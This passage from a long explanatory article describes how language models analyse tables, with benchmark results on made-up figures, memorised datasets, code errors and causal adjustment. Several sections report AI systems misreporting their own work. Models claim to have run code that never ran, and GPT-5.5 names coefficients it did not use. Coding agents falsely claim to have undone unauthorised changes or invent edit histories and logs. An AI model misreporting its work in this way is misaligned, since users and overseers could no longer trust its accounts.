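| Pattern without enough evidence | "Deliveries got slower", if the rows were in date order | Shuffling the rows often produces an equally strong pattern |
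| Claimed computation | "I ran a script, and the mean is 5 days" | No program ran |

Unlike an invented figure, an arithmetic error comes from a calculation on the data, as when a model adds the six delivery times and wrongly gets 28. The distinction is not always clear. For example, GPT-4.1 calculated the charge per mile for ten taxi rides and then estimated the average for all 171, and some models return the same round number whatever the true count is.

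An unsupported conclusion can also be true. Express orders usually do arrive sooner, and the mean of the log is 5 days. But the model would probably have written the same sentence if this warehouse's express service had been slower than its ordinary one, and a manager would want to know that.

### 2,361 companies out of 14,036

In September 2025 Bradshaw gave ChatGPT a file of British companies' gender pay gaps and asked what proportion had a gap favouring women. ChatGPT replied that 2,361 of the 14,036 companies, or 16.8%, had a negative mean hourly gap. It gave this answer without code but offered to show the code. The division is correct, but Online Journalism Blog marks the answer as wrong.

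The total is certainly wrong. The blog describes the file as having 10,000 rows, and one of Claude's replies identifies it as the data for 2024–25. PwC's *Closing the pay gap* (2025) counts 10,701 companies that disclosed a gap for that year, and Attwood, in *Gender pay gap*, counts 10,728 by 7 April 2025. Late reports can't make up the difference, because only about 11,000 employers had to report, according to HRreview's *Gender pay gap ‘largely unchanged’ as most UK employers report disparities*.

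The true share is harder to establish because the blog doesn't give it. HRreview reports that 8,294 of the 10,650 employers that reported on time had a gap favouring men. The other 2,356, or 22.1%, had either a gap favouring women or no gap. These figures match Attwood's for the median gap, so at most about 22% of these employers had a median gap favouring women. ChatGPT's answer was about the mean gap, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

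ChatGPT's 2,361 is close to 2,356, but this may be a coincidence, since the two numbers describe different measures and the second includes employers with no gap. If 2,361 were the right count, dividing it by PwC's total would give 22.1% instead of 16.8%, so the invented total alone would have put the answer out by about five percentage points.

### Answers that come from the column names

A model can infer a lot from a table's column names before it reads any numbers. If the columns are fathers' heights and children's heights, for example, anyone can tell from the names alone which influences the other.

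Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much models rely on such knowledge. They asked models which columns cause which in nine public datasets with known causal relationships, on subjects from family heights to cement. The models received either the column names and the data, the names alone, the data under made-up names such as "bryoto" and "nienet", or neither names nor data. Each test was repeated with the columns in 15 random orders, because models tended to assume that each column causes the next one.

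The table gives each model's F1 score for finding the causal links, averaged over the nine datasets:

| Model | Names and data | Names only | Data only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Claude 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Removing the data made almost no difference to the average scores, and four of the five rose slightly. On the family heights dataset, GPT-4 scored a perfect 1.0 both with and without the data, but only 0.29 when it had the data without the real names. The data did help in some cases, such as a dataset about ecosystems, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.74 with the data and 0.55 without them.

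In another test, Cai and colleagues switched the numbers between columns so that the causal order in the data ran backwards. The models mostly kept giving the original answers. GPT-4 Turbo still scored 0.67 and Claude 2 scored 0.69 when measured against the original relationships. If a user's table reversed the usual relationship, the models would therefore mostly have reported the usual one anyway.

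These scores are out of date because the models date from 2023 or earlier. The task also makes the data look less useful than they are for most questions, because even statisticians find it difficult to tell from numbers alone which of two columns is the cause. (Models that try often make the separate error of reporting a correlation as a cause.) The numbers would matter more for a question about an average.

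Newer models still bring outside knowledge to a table. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 well-known datasets in which each row belongs to a class, such as a species of iris. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked the model to classify rows from that class. A method that learns only from the examples can't name a class it has never seen, so all eight of the simple statistical methods they tried scored zero. Opus 4.6 gave the missing class almost every time for the iris data and for a breast cancer dataset, so it must have remembered those datasets from training.

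Models are less likely to rely on memory when they analyse a company's private records, but they can still make wrong assumptions about what the columns mean. Bradshaw asked four chat products for the biggest pay gap among football clubs in a file with no column identifying football clubs. Gemini used an industry code that covers all sports clubs. Copilot searched for company names containing "football club" or "fc", and GPT-5 in ChatGPT for names containing "football". Claude's search terms included "limited" and "plc", which excluded hardly any companies. None of the answers was correct. Only the older GPT-4o asked how to identify the clubs before answering.

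### Patterns without enough evidence

Suppose the delivery log is in date order. The first three orders took 3 days on average and the last three took 7, so deliveries did get slower in these six rows, but that may not reflect a change at the warehouse. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six orders come last, and in three of them the last three are at least as slow as in the log. Random order would therefore produce a slowdown at least this large 15% of the time, and a difference at least this large in either direction 30% of the time.

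This kind of error is subtler than inventing a total, because the 3 and the 7 can be computed from the data, even though they don't support the general claim that deliveries are getting slower.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether a model can find real patterns by reading a table directly. They gave Opus 4.6 a table of examples with known classes, followed by rows to classify, and compared it with the eight simple methods, including logistic regression and finding the most similar examples. They excluded datasets that the model remembered or that no method could learn, which left 11. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that 0 is the score from always choosing the most common class and 1 is the score of the best simple method.

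Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.42. The comparison is demanding, because a different method may be the best one for each dataset, but these are standard methods that run in seconds on a laptop. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five explanations for the gap and could rule out four of them:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap too much | Move the classes apart until they no longer overlap | The simple methods succeed, while Opus 4.6 stays at about 0.4 |
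| CSV hides the columns | Include the answer as one of up to 60 columns | Opus 4.6 finds and copies it almost perfectly |
| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| There are too many rows to classify at once | Ask for a half or a quarter of them at a time | No improvement |
| There are too many columns to combine | Spread the same information over more columns | Opus 4.6 gets worse, while the simple methods hold steady or improve |

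The last test replaced a dataset's columns with random mixtures of them, ranging in number from one to the original number of columns. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so a method that can combine columns should do at least as well with more of them. With about 16 or more, Opus 4.6 did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class. The same thing happened when simple two-column patterns were spread over as many as 64 columns.

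In the RADAR tests of flawed tables, models did better on wide tables than on narrow ones with the same number of tokens. The two results are compatible because most RADAR questions use a few columns and many rows, while predicting a class can require weighing every column at once. Random mixtures are also an extreme case, since they spread the useful information across all the columns. In an ordinary table, one or two columns may contain most of it, and Opus 4.6 was good at finding a single useful column.

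The model's explanations of its method were less accurate than its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki made 20 simple two-column patterns, such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. They gave the model 60 labelled points from each, and asked it to classify other points and explain the rule it had used. They then drew the boundary that the stated rule would produce. Both the predictions and the rule fitted the true pattern in 6 of the 20 cases. In 4 more, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong, and in the other 10 both were wrong.

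Sixty points may be too few to reveal some of these patterns, which would partly explain the failure. In separate runs on the same patterns, a standard statistical method gave the same answer as the model for 91.6% of points, so the model's guesses were often reasonable. But it presented the rule as an explanation either way. If a model's rule is that customers leave when they are under 30 and spend less than £50 a month, a shop may act on that rule long after forgetting the predictions.

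### Looking for planted patterns with code

A model that runs code doesn't have to compare columns by reading them, but it still has to decide what to look for. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this step by adding patterns to public tables of 1,000 rows. For example, an outcome can peak at a middle value of one column and fall on both sides. A separate program checks that the peak is visible in the finished table. The model is then asked which column has the peak and at what value. It can't answer from memory, because the pattern isn't in the original table.

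All six models could run Python. They were good at finding problems with the data, such as a category label that really means "unknown", but much worse at finding how the columns affect the outcome:

| Model | Problems with the data | Effects of columns | Effects, with prepared statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
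| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

For the last column, Jia and colleagues also gave the models precomputed statistics, including the fitted effect of each column and of pairs of columns. The gain suggests that the models had mostly been failing to choose the right analysis. Each model answered only 64 questions about effects, so the margin of error for a single score is up to 12 points either way.

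A program can produce a false pattern. In one table of motorway traffic, the effect planted in the data depended on the month and the temperature together. GPT-5.6 Luna compared pairs of columns using several measures of how strongly each pair jointly relates to traffic, and wrongly chose the month and the weather description.

There are 12 months and 28 weather descriptions, so this pair divides 1,000 rows into 336 possible groups, or about three rows per group. By chance alone, the average of three rows varies about 58% as much as a single row, measured by standard deviation. Splitting the month and the temperature at their medians instead gives four groups of about 250 rows, whose averages vary only about 6% as much as a single row. Unless the measure corrects for this, the pair with many tiny groups looks strongly related to traffic even if it isn't. Jia and colleagues offer this as a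 possible explanation for Luna's choice.

With Python alone, the models also found fewer of the effects when the question used business language (32.8%) than when it used statistical terms (51.0%). A manager is more likely to ask about a "sweet spot" than an "inverted-U relationship", and the model then has to work out which analysis to run.

SleuthBench measures missed patterns better than false alarms. Nearly every question states or implies that a pattern exists, and the prompt told the models to return only the answer, so they had no room to express doubt. One exception is a type of question about a group with very few rows, where the right reply is "not enough evidence". A user who asks "which factor drives our sales?" likewise implies that a pattern exists, and if the model picks the wrong column, its reply still reads like a finding.

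### Code that never ran

A claimed computation is a false statement about what the model did, and the number reported with it may be right or wrong.

Users sometimes invite such claims. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines conversations in which people asked a chatbot to run code. One reply began "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and then gave plausible output that the model had made up. Another stated that "the random function returned the number 3". A model can often correctly predict the output of a short program that formats some text, but nobody can work out which number a random function returned by reading the program.

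In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for fabricated runs in models' responses to 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Two automated annotators screened the suspicious responses, then two experts checked them and confirmed ten cases in which a model had fabricated a run. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of specialised models that solved almost none of the problems, and two from the fairly small Qwen-3.6-27B.

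Ten fabrications is very few, since the main test alone produced over 20,000 responses, and none of the ten came from a leading model. But the search looked for particular wording, so it would have missed fabrications phrased differently. The tests were also textbook problems with all the numbers in the question, and a model may have more opportunities to claim work it hasn't done in a chat about a messy spreadsheet.

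The leading models had a milder version of the problem. One task was to calculate how the smell from a factory spreads on an overcast night, using Turner's published coefficients. GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, used Briggs's coefficients in its program but stated that it had used Turner's. The rest of the calculation was correct. The program ran without an error, so only someone who compared the code with the explanation would have noticed. The equivalent for a table would be a model that calculates a mean and reports it as a median.

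A model's output can also include a claim that the answer was checked. Ran and colleagues cite a case from an earlier benchmark in which QwQ-32B's output contained a statement that the answer had been tested numerically, but no calculation. The test described could not have established the conclusion even if the model had run it.

Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks on a computer, have produced more elaborate fabrications. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026) describes one that repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorised change when it hadn't, and another that made up a history of edits after causing a crash. The paper's definition of fabrication includes fake terminal logs and data fields. Text in a reply that looks like program output therefore does not prove that a program ran.

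### Why wrong answers look right

Most of the wrong answers described so far are silent errors, which come with no error message or other sign of failure. They also tend to have features that people associate with careful work: a sensible size, exact decimals, figures that agree with each other and a clear explanation.

A feature helps a reader judge an answer only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. In terms of odds:

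odds that the answer is right, given the feature = odds before × P(feature | right) / P(feature | wrong)

If a model writes clearly whether it is right or wrong, the probability of clear writing is close to 1 in both cases, so clear writing barely changes the odds that the answer is right. Clear writing is usually stronger evidence when it comes from a human analyst. Someone who writes "16.8%" has normally counted something and divided, because making up a convincing figure takes some nerve and risks blame. A language model predicts likely text, and a likely answer to a question about a proportion contains a count, a total and a percentage, whether or not the rows were counted.

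A model can give an answer of a sensible size without calculating. If a column holds fifty whole numbers from 0 to 10, all equally likely, like those in McKinney's test, a guess of 250 would fall within 10% of the true total about three times in four. A reader can still check an answer against hard limits, since a mean must lie between the smallest and largest values and a count can't exceed the number of rows. ChatGPT's count of 14,036 companies is more than the number of rows, which a reader could see by scrolling to the bottom of the file. But this check would miss all the mistaken means for the delivery log, because they lie between its smallest and largest values, 2 and 12.

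It is safer not to tell the model what size of answer to expect. Ran and colleagues gave models the same calculation problems with and without multiple-choice options. When a model's result was far off, it often picked the option nearest to it, sometimes after writing that its result wasn't listed. A user who mentions that the figure should be around 20% may get an answer near 20% whatever the data show.

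Decimals look like evidence of calculation, and in small tables a reader can check them. The mean of six whole numbers is a multiple of one sixth, so to two places it must end in .00, .17, .33, .50, .67 or .83. The 3.60 that comes from missing row E therefore can't be right. Random decimals would pass this check only 6% of the time, so passing is fairly strong evidence that a figure wasn't simply invented. The check doesn't rule out a mistake in addition, because a wrong total of 28 gives a mean of 4.67, which passes.

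The same test works for percentages. Among 400 orders, each order accounts for 0.25 percentage points, so a late rate of 8.1% is impossible. The test can't detect errors among 10,000 orders, because every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

Figures that agree with each other are also easy to check, but their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. Dividing 2,361 by 14,036 gives the reported 16.8% whether or not either count is right. Once a model has written two numbers, it can calculate a percentage from them in one step, while counting 10,000 rows takes thousands of steps.

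Checking the headline figure against its breakdown can be more useful. Claude told Bradshaw that 380 companies were located in Birmingham, then listed the main postcode areas, including 24 companies in the "Solihull area" and 16 in the "Redditch area". Those are different towns, so at least 40 of the 380 companies were not in Birmingham. Claude had counted all postcodes beginning with B, which also cover Solihull and Redditch.

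A reader can check a fluent explanation by testing its specific claims. If the explanation includes a rule, such as that orders over 20 kg arrive late, the reader can apply it to ten rows and see whether it holds. Garnelo and Czarnecki did essentially this when they drew the boundaries implied by the model's rules, and 14 of the 20 rules failed. A reader can't test an explanation this way if it contains no specific rule or number.

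The absence of an error message can't be tested, and it carries no information when a model reads a table directly. A program that tries to add "n/a" to 12 will usually stop and report the problem. A model reading the same column generates the next token regardless, because no step can fail in that way. Even when a program has run, the lack of an error shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions, as it did for GPT-5.5's program with the wrong coefficients.

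## What running code changes

Many programs that give wrong answers, like GPT-5.5's program for the factory smell, do the arithmetic correctly. The mistakes are in the instructions the model wrote.

### What happens at each step

To find the mean of the delivery log, the model looks at the column names, and perhaps a few rows, and writes a program:

```
import pandas as pd
log = pd.read_csv("log.csv")
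print(log["days"].mean())
```

The computer prints 5.0, and the model reports a mean of 5 days.

| Step | Model or computer | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the column names | Model | Takes "days" to mean working days |
| Write the program | Model | Averages the wrong column or leaves out rows |
| Run the program | Computer | None, if the program and the file are right |
| Report the output | Model | Calls a median a mean |

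Only running the program is exact. The computer adds 10,000 numbers as reliably as six, and it gets the same mean every time it runs this program on this file. Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu (2025), in *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning*, put this as an approximation:

P(right answer) ≈ P(right program)

The approximation ignores the step where the model reports the program's output. A model rarely miscopies a single number, but if the program prints 200 rows and the model adds some of them up in its reply, it is again working directly from the rows instead of using code.

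The model can also go through the steps several times. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a cycle of thought, action and observation, which repeats until the model has an answer. If the model misspells a column name, the program stops with an error and the model can correct the name, but picking the wrong column produces no error to prompt a second look.

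The idea of leaving the arithmetic to a program took hold in late 2022. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits it to Chen and colleagues and to Gao and colleagues, who had language models write programs for the calculations in a problem. Chen and colleagues called their method Program of Thoughts and described its purpose as "disentangling computation from reasoning". Researchers had already worked on translating questions into database queries, but mostly with models trained for that one task.

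### The same questions with and without code

To measure what code adds, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions both ways. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with tables of athletes' medals, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. For direct reading, the models received the table and reasoned in writing. For code execution, they received only the names of the database's tables and columns, along with examples of questions and matching queries. They wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, and a database ran it. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

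| Model and method | Small tables | Large tables | Original facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct reading | 74.2 | 56.1 | 69.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, query | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct reading | 77.6 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, query | 75.3 | 72.4 | 65.3 | 65.1 |

Queries had no advantage on small tables, which averaged 54 words. They were ahead by 15 to 17 points on large tables, which averaged 349 words, less than a page of text.

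Kulkarni and colleagues altered some of the data, so a model that relied on memorised facts about the athlete's real career would get the answer wrong. GPT-4o scored 21 points lower on the altered data than on the original when it read the tables directly, but only 3 points lower when it used queries. The two sets contain different questions, but if harder questions explained the drop in direct reading, the query score should have fallen much more than it did.

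Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Program of Thoughts, in which the model saw the whole table and wrote a Python program that stored the values it needed as variables. GPT-4o scored 62.2% this way on small tables and 50.2% on large ones. This was worse than ordinary written reasoning, probably because the model still had to find the values by reading and copy them into the program. The same thing can happen in a chat when a user pastes a table instead of uploading a file and the model types the numbers into its script. Any copying errors then carry through to the result.

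Queries weren't better on every kind of question. On the hardest ones, such as finding the shortest span of years in which a swimmer won gold, silver and bronze in the same event, GPT-4o scored 66.7% with queries and 64.1% by direct reading. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.2% with queries and 65.9% by direct reading. Such questions need complicated queries. The faults Kulkarni and colleagues list include queries that return only one row when several answers are right, refer to columns that don't exist, or ignore a condition such as "after 2015".

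Pándy and colleagues compared direct reading with running code on 497 calculation questions about tables from company financial reports. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, answered 29.4% correctly by direct reading and 36.4% with code. The gain is small because the tables are hard for a program to use, with two levels of headings and cells such as "$1,146.2" that mix numbers with symbols.

Pándy and colleagues then rewrote each table as a list in which every number came with its row name and headings. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 52.6% with code but lowered it to 21.3% without code. Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 4.8% when reading tables directly and 53.7% with code and rewritten tables. Both models are weak by current standards, but the results show that a program needs labelled numbers.

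### An evaluation on census data

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) tested models on policy analysts' work. The authors' employer, the research organisation Mathematica, built 35 tasks on individual records from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Some tasks require descriptive figures, such as estimates for the whole population, and others require causal effects.

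With code execution, the models wrote Python, ran it on the real records and could refine it. A post about the work by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), also called *Trusting your LLM*, gives accuracy on the descriptive tasks as 75% to 92%, depending on the model.

The post doesn't give the number of descriptive tasks. If each model had one attempt per task, both percentages would be possible only with 12 or 24 tasks, and the best model would have got two or four more tasks right than the worst, respectively. The models' ranking is therefore uncertain, although even the best one made at least one mistake.

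The evaluation also had a "reasoning only" condition, in which the models made large errors. They had neither code nor data, so they could only recall published figures or guess, and their errors don't show how well they read tables directly. Dotter and Shao used the condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the models' training. The improvement from "reasoning only" to code therefore combines the effect of having the data with the effect of running a program.

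In survey records, unlike the delivery log, people in the sample can stand for different numbers of people in the population. Suppose three respondents aged 20, 30 and 70 have survey weights of 50, 50 and 200. The plain mean of their ages is 40, but the estimate for the 300 people they represent is 55. A program that leaves out the weights prints 40 and gives no warning. To avoid this error, the model has to detect that the survey uses weights and find the column that holds them. Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered accuracy in all the models.

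### Errors that remain

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write Python to answer questions about government open data, in tables averaging 210,000 rows. It then sorted the wrong answers of one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by cause.

Missing filters were the most common cause, at 32.4%. Many government tables contain totals among the ordinary rows. If a town has one row for 480 men, one for 520 women and one for a total of 1,000, a program that adds up the column without filtering out the total reports 2,000 residents. The question won't mention the total row, so the model has to identify it.

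A filter can also look for a value that isn't in the column. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that selects rows where the country is "United States" when the column contains "USA". The program finds no rows, so a count comes out as zero.

Showing the model more rows before it writes the program doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Hasegawa and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the column details and the first ten rows, it got 30.8% of the question sets right. With up to 200 rows, it got 27.5%. With a summary suited to each kind of column, such as a list of all the categories in a text column, it got 36.0%. With only 211 question sets, these differences could be due to chance, but a list of categories would show the model that the column uses "USA".

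Faulty data conversion accounted for another 23.2% of the errors. Some programs left numbers such as "1,234,567" as text, and others misread dates that put the day first. A program that assumes the American order reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April.

Converting cells to numbers can even cause the same errors as reading the table directly. Suppose someone typed "12 days" instead of 12 for order E. A common pandas setting turns any cell that isn't a number into a blank, and the mean then skips it. The program prints 3.6, the same wrong answer that a model gets by overlooking the row. RADAR showed that models running code still get many answers wrong on tables with planted flaws, even when they are nearly perfect on clean ones.

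Joins cause errors when a question needs two tables. A join matches rows that share a value, such as an order number. Yan and colleagues describe a program that had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't match them by rank. It paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows instead of five. Another program kept only the years that appeared in both tables, which dropped a year from the analysis without warning.

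A correct calculation can still be reported in the wrong units. In one of Pándy and colleagues' tables, fixed-price sales rose from $1,036.9 to $1,146.2 between two years. Dividing the change by the earlier figure gives 0.105, which should be reported as 10.5%. In a later version of their system, Qwen3 4B made 199 errors, and the largest group the researchers identified was 34 answers that should have been percentages. Adding an instruction to give percentage changes in percent raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.6%. Further rules raised it to 70.8%, but the researchers based the rules on mistakes from the same questions, so accuracy would probably be lower on new ones.

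A program can also do a different calculation from the one the user wants. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) mentions a plan that averaged the books' average ratings when the question required the average rating across all reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has nine reviews averaging three stars, the first method gives 4 and the second gives 3.2.

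Choosing the wrong data is less common. Wrong tables made up 4.3% of the errors that Hasegawa and colleagues classified.

### Error rates on 2026 benchmarks

Ma and colleagues tested three models as agents that could query databases and run Python. Each of the 104 questions needed data from at least two databases, and the researchers had deliberately made the data messy. For example, the same book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. GPT-5.5 was right in 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. A reply counted as right if it contained the correct answer, even if it also contained wrong information.

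GPT-5 attributed 57% of the wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a plan that couldn't have worked and 11% to the wrong data. In one faulty implementation, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients' sex. When GPT-5.4 classified the same attempts, the figures were 44%, 42% and 13%. The boundary between a bad plan and bad code is evidently unclear, but choosing the wrong data was the least common cause in both classifications.

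Yan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.0% on KramaBench, a set of 104 tasks that involve finding the right files and analysing them, when it worked in a plain cycle of reasoning, code and output. Human experts scored 76.8% in an earlier study. Hasegawa and colleagues' questions, many of which have several parts, were harder. Using software that let the models revise their programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash got every part right in 39.3% of the question sets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 38.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53.4% when each part was counted separately.

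Scores are higher on more conventional database questions. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions spread across conversations. GPT-5.2 answered 86.4% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58.7% correctly without written reasoning and 77.6% with it. Written reasoning did little for counting identical items, but here the model uses it to work out what to ask the database.

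In a long analysis, one wrong result can lead to errors in later ones. On *AvalancheBench* (2026), which covers three business analyses, the best system earned 82% of the points. Across the systems tested, misreading the requirements accounted for 51.5% of the points lost, and reusing a wrong result from another question accounted for 29%.

All these benchmarks overstate how often code goes wrong on ordinary questions, because their designers wanted difficult tasks. Hasegawa and colleagues, for example, removed questions on which four older models all agreed. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

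Some of the recorded errors are caused by faults in the benchmarks. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined 660 columns that a benchmark had marked as wrong and attributed 33% of the mismatches to the benchmark. Qiao and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 60.2% on the database benchmark BIRD in 2025, but Ma and colleagues cite an annotation error rate of 52.8% in one subset of BIRD, and a model can't get a high score by answering correctly if the answer key is wrong that often.

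The failures are usually silent errors, meaning wrong results that look normal. Yan and colleagues examined 1,054 tasks that an agent called DS-STAR had attempted with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored zero on 580 of them, and 405 of those (69.8%) were silent errors. Most of the rest failed in a visible or unclassified way, including 84 tasks with no usable answer. DS-STAR already had a model check the work, so a model's approval of its own program doesn't guarantee that the result is right.

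### When the model doesn't run code

Being able to run code doesn't help if the model answers without doing so. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open-weight models failed to use a calculator they needed, across 4,000 arithmetic problems. The researchers first gave each model every problem ten times without a calculator. If a model failed a problem at least once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. They then made a calculator available and recorded whether the model used it.

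| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Times it didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 140 (24%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 581 (70%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 1,204 (74%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 1,559 (75%) |

Some of the skipped cases still ended in a correct answer, because a model that fails once in ten attempts is usually right. Qwen3-8B more often made the opposite mistake, using the calculator on 1,526 of the 3,422 problems it could reliably solve alone.

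Cheng and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal values, whether the model needed a calculator. This worked moderately well for most of the models. Most of the mismatches between needing the calculator and using it arose because the model's action didn't follow this internal signal. Better recognition of hard sums may therefore not be enough to make a model use its calculator.

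Larger models run code more readily, though not always. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of a set of maths problems chosen to encourage it, and GPT-5 on 73.7%. These tests did not use tables, and a chat product's instructions may change how often its model runs code. Anthropic advises asking for code explicitly in borderline cases, which is sensible for any product.

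Microsoft warned more bluntly about calculating with Excel's COPILOT function. The latest version of *COPILOT Function* says to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and warns against using the function for financial reporting and legal documents. The page names the underlying model as GPT-4.1 mini, which got 72 of 100 lookups right in the earlier test with 1,000 rows.

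Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* describes a user who ignored the warning, typed =COPILOT("sum the numbers above") and got 15. Office Watch repeated the test and couldn't work out where the 15 came from. Adding "all" to the request produced a very different wrong answer.

When Microsoft withdrew the function, it directed users to the Copilot side pane to summarise, classify and generate text, and to look things up on the web (*Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot can now "plan, run, and verify results directly in your workbook".

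A spreadsheet user can also ask any chat product for a formula instead of a number. For the delivery log, =AVERAGE(B2:B7) returns 5 and shows which cells it covers, and the result updates to 3.33 if someone corrects the 12 to a 2.

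## Causal effects from records

A spreadsheet formula can compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, but the difference doesn't show whether the treatment helped, because doctors may have treated the patients who were least likely to recover. To find out, a model has to compare treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike. This takes more counting than a mean or a rate does, and the model also has to decide which patients are similar enough to compare.

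### Twenty patients

Suppose a table has one row for each of 20 patients. The columns give the severity of the illness, whether the patient received the treatment and whether the patient recovered. Counting the rows gives:

| Patients | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered | Difference in recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 2 of 2 (100%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | +0.125 |
| Severe cases | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | +0.50 |
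| All | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | −0.10 |

Across all 20 patients, treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, but they recovered more often among mild cases and much more often among severe cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite example, a treatment that looks helpful overall but harms both younger and older patients.

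The raw difference of −0.10 is misleading because severity is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Eight of the ten treated patients were severe cases, compared with two of the ten untreated ones, and severe cases recover less often with or without the treatment.

The quantity of interest is usually the average treatment effect, the average difference in outcome if everyone were treated compared with if no one were. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, then:

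average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all patients

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so an analyst has to estimate the average from different patients. Adjustment does this by comparing treated and untreated records within groups that are alike, then averaging over the groups:

adjusted effect = sum over groups of (group's share of all patients) × (treated rate − untreated rate)

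Half of the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, so the adjusted effect is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.3125. The treatment appears to raise the recovery rate by about 31 percentage points, although it appeared to lower the rate by 10 points in the raw comparison.

The answer also depends on which patients are averaged over. Weighting the groups by the number of treated patients (two mild and eight severe) gives +0.425, the average effect on the patients who received the treatment. If a model reports "the effect" without naming the population, readers can't tell which average it is.

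*Eliciting Causal Abilities in Large Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions behind the formula. The table must record every confounder, so recording severity would not be enough if doctors also considered age. Every group must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. The treatment must mean the same thing for everyone, and treating one patient must not change another's outcome.

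Even the choice of groups depends on facts outside the table. If staff recorded severity a week after the treatment began, the treatment might have made some cases severe, and adjusting for severity would hide that harm. If a coin toss had also decided who got the treatment, the raw −0.10 would be the right estimate. The 20 rows would look the same either way, so no calculation on them can show which number to report.

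### How one misread record changes the effect

To calculate the adjusted effect by direct reading, a model has to sort the rows by two columns and get eight counts right: the number of patients and the number of recoveries in each of the four combinations of severity and treatment. Some mistakes matter much more than others:

| Misread record | Adjusted effect | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3125 | −0.10 |
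| Treated mild patient read as not recovered | +0.0625 | −0.20 |
| Untreated severe patient read as recovered | +0.0625 | −0.20 |
| Treated severe patient read as not recovered | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Untreated mild patient read as not recovered | +0.375 | 0 |

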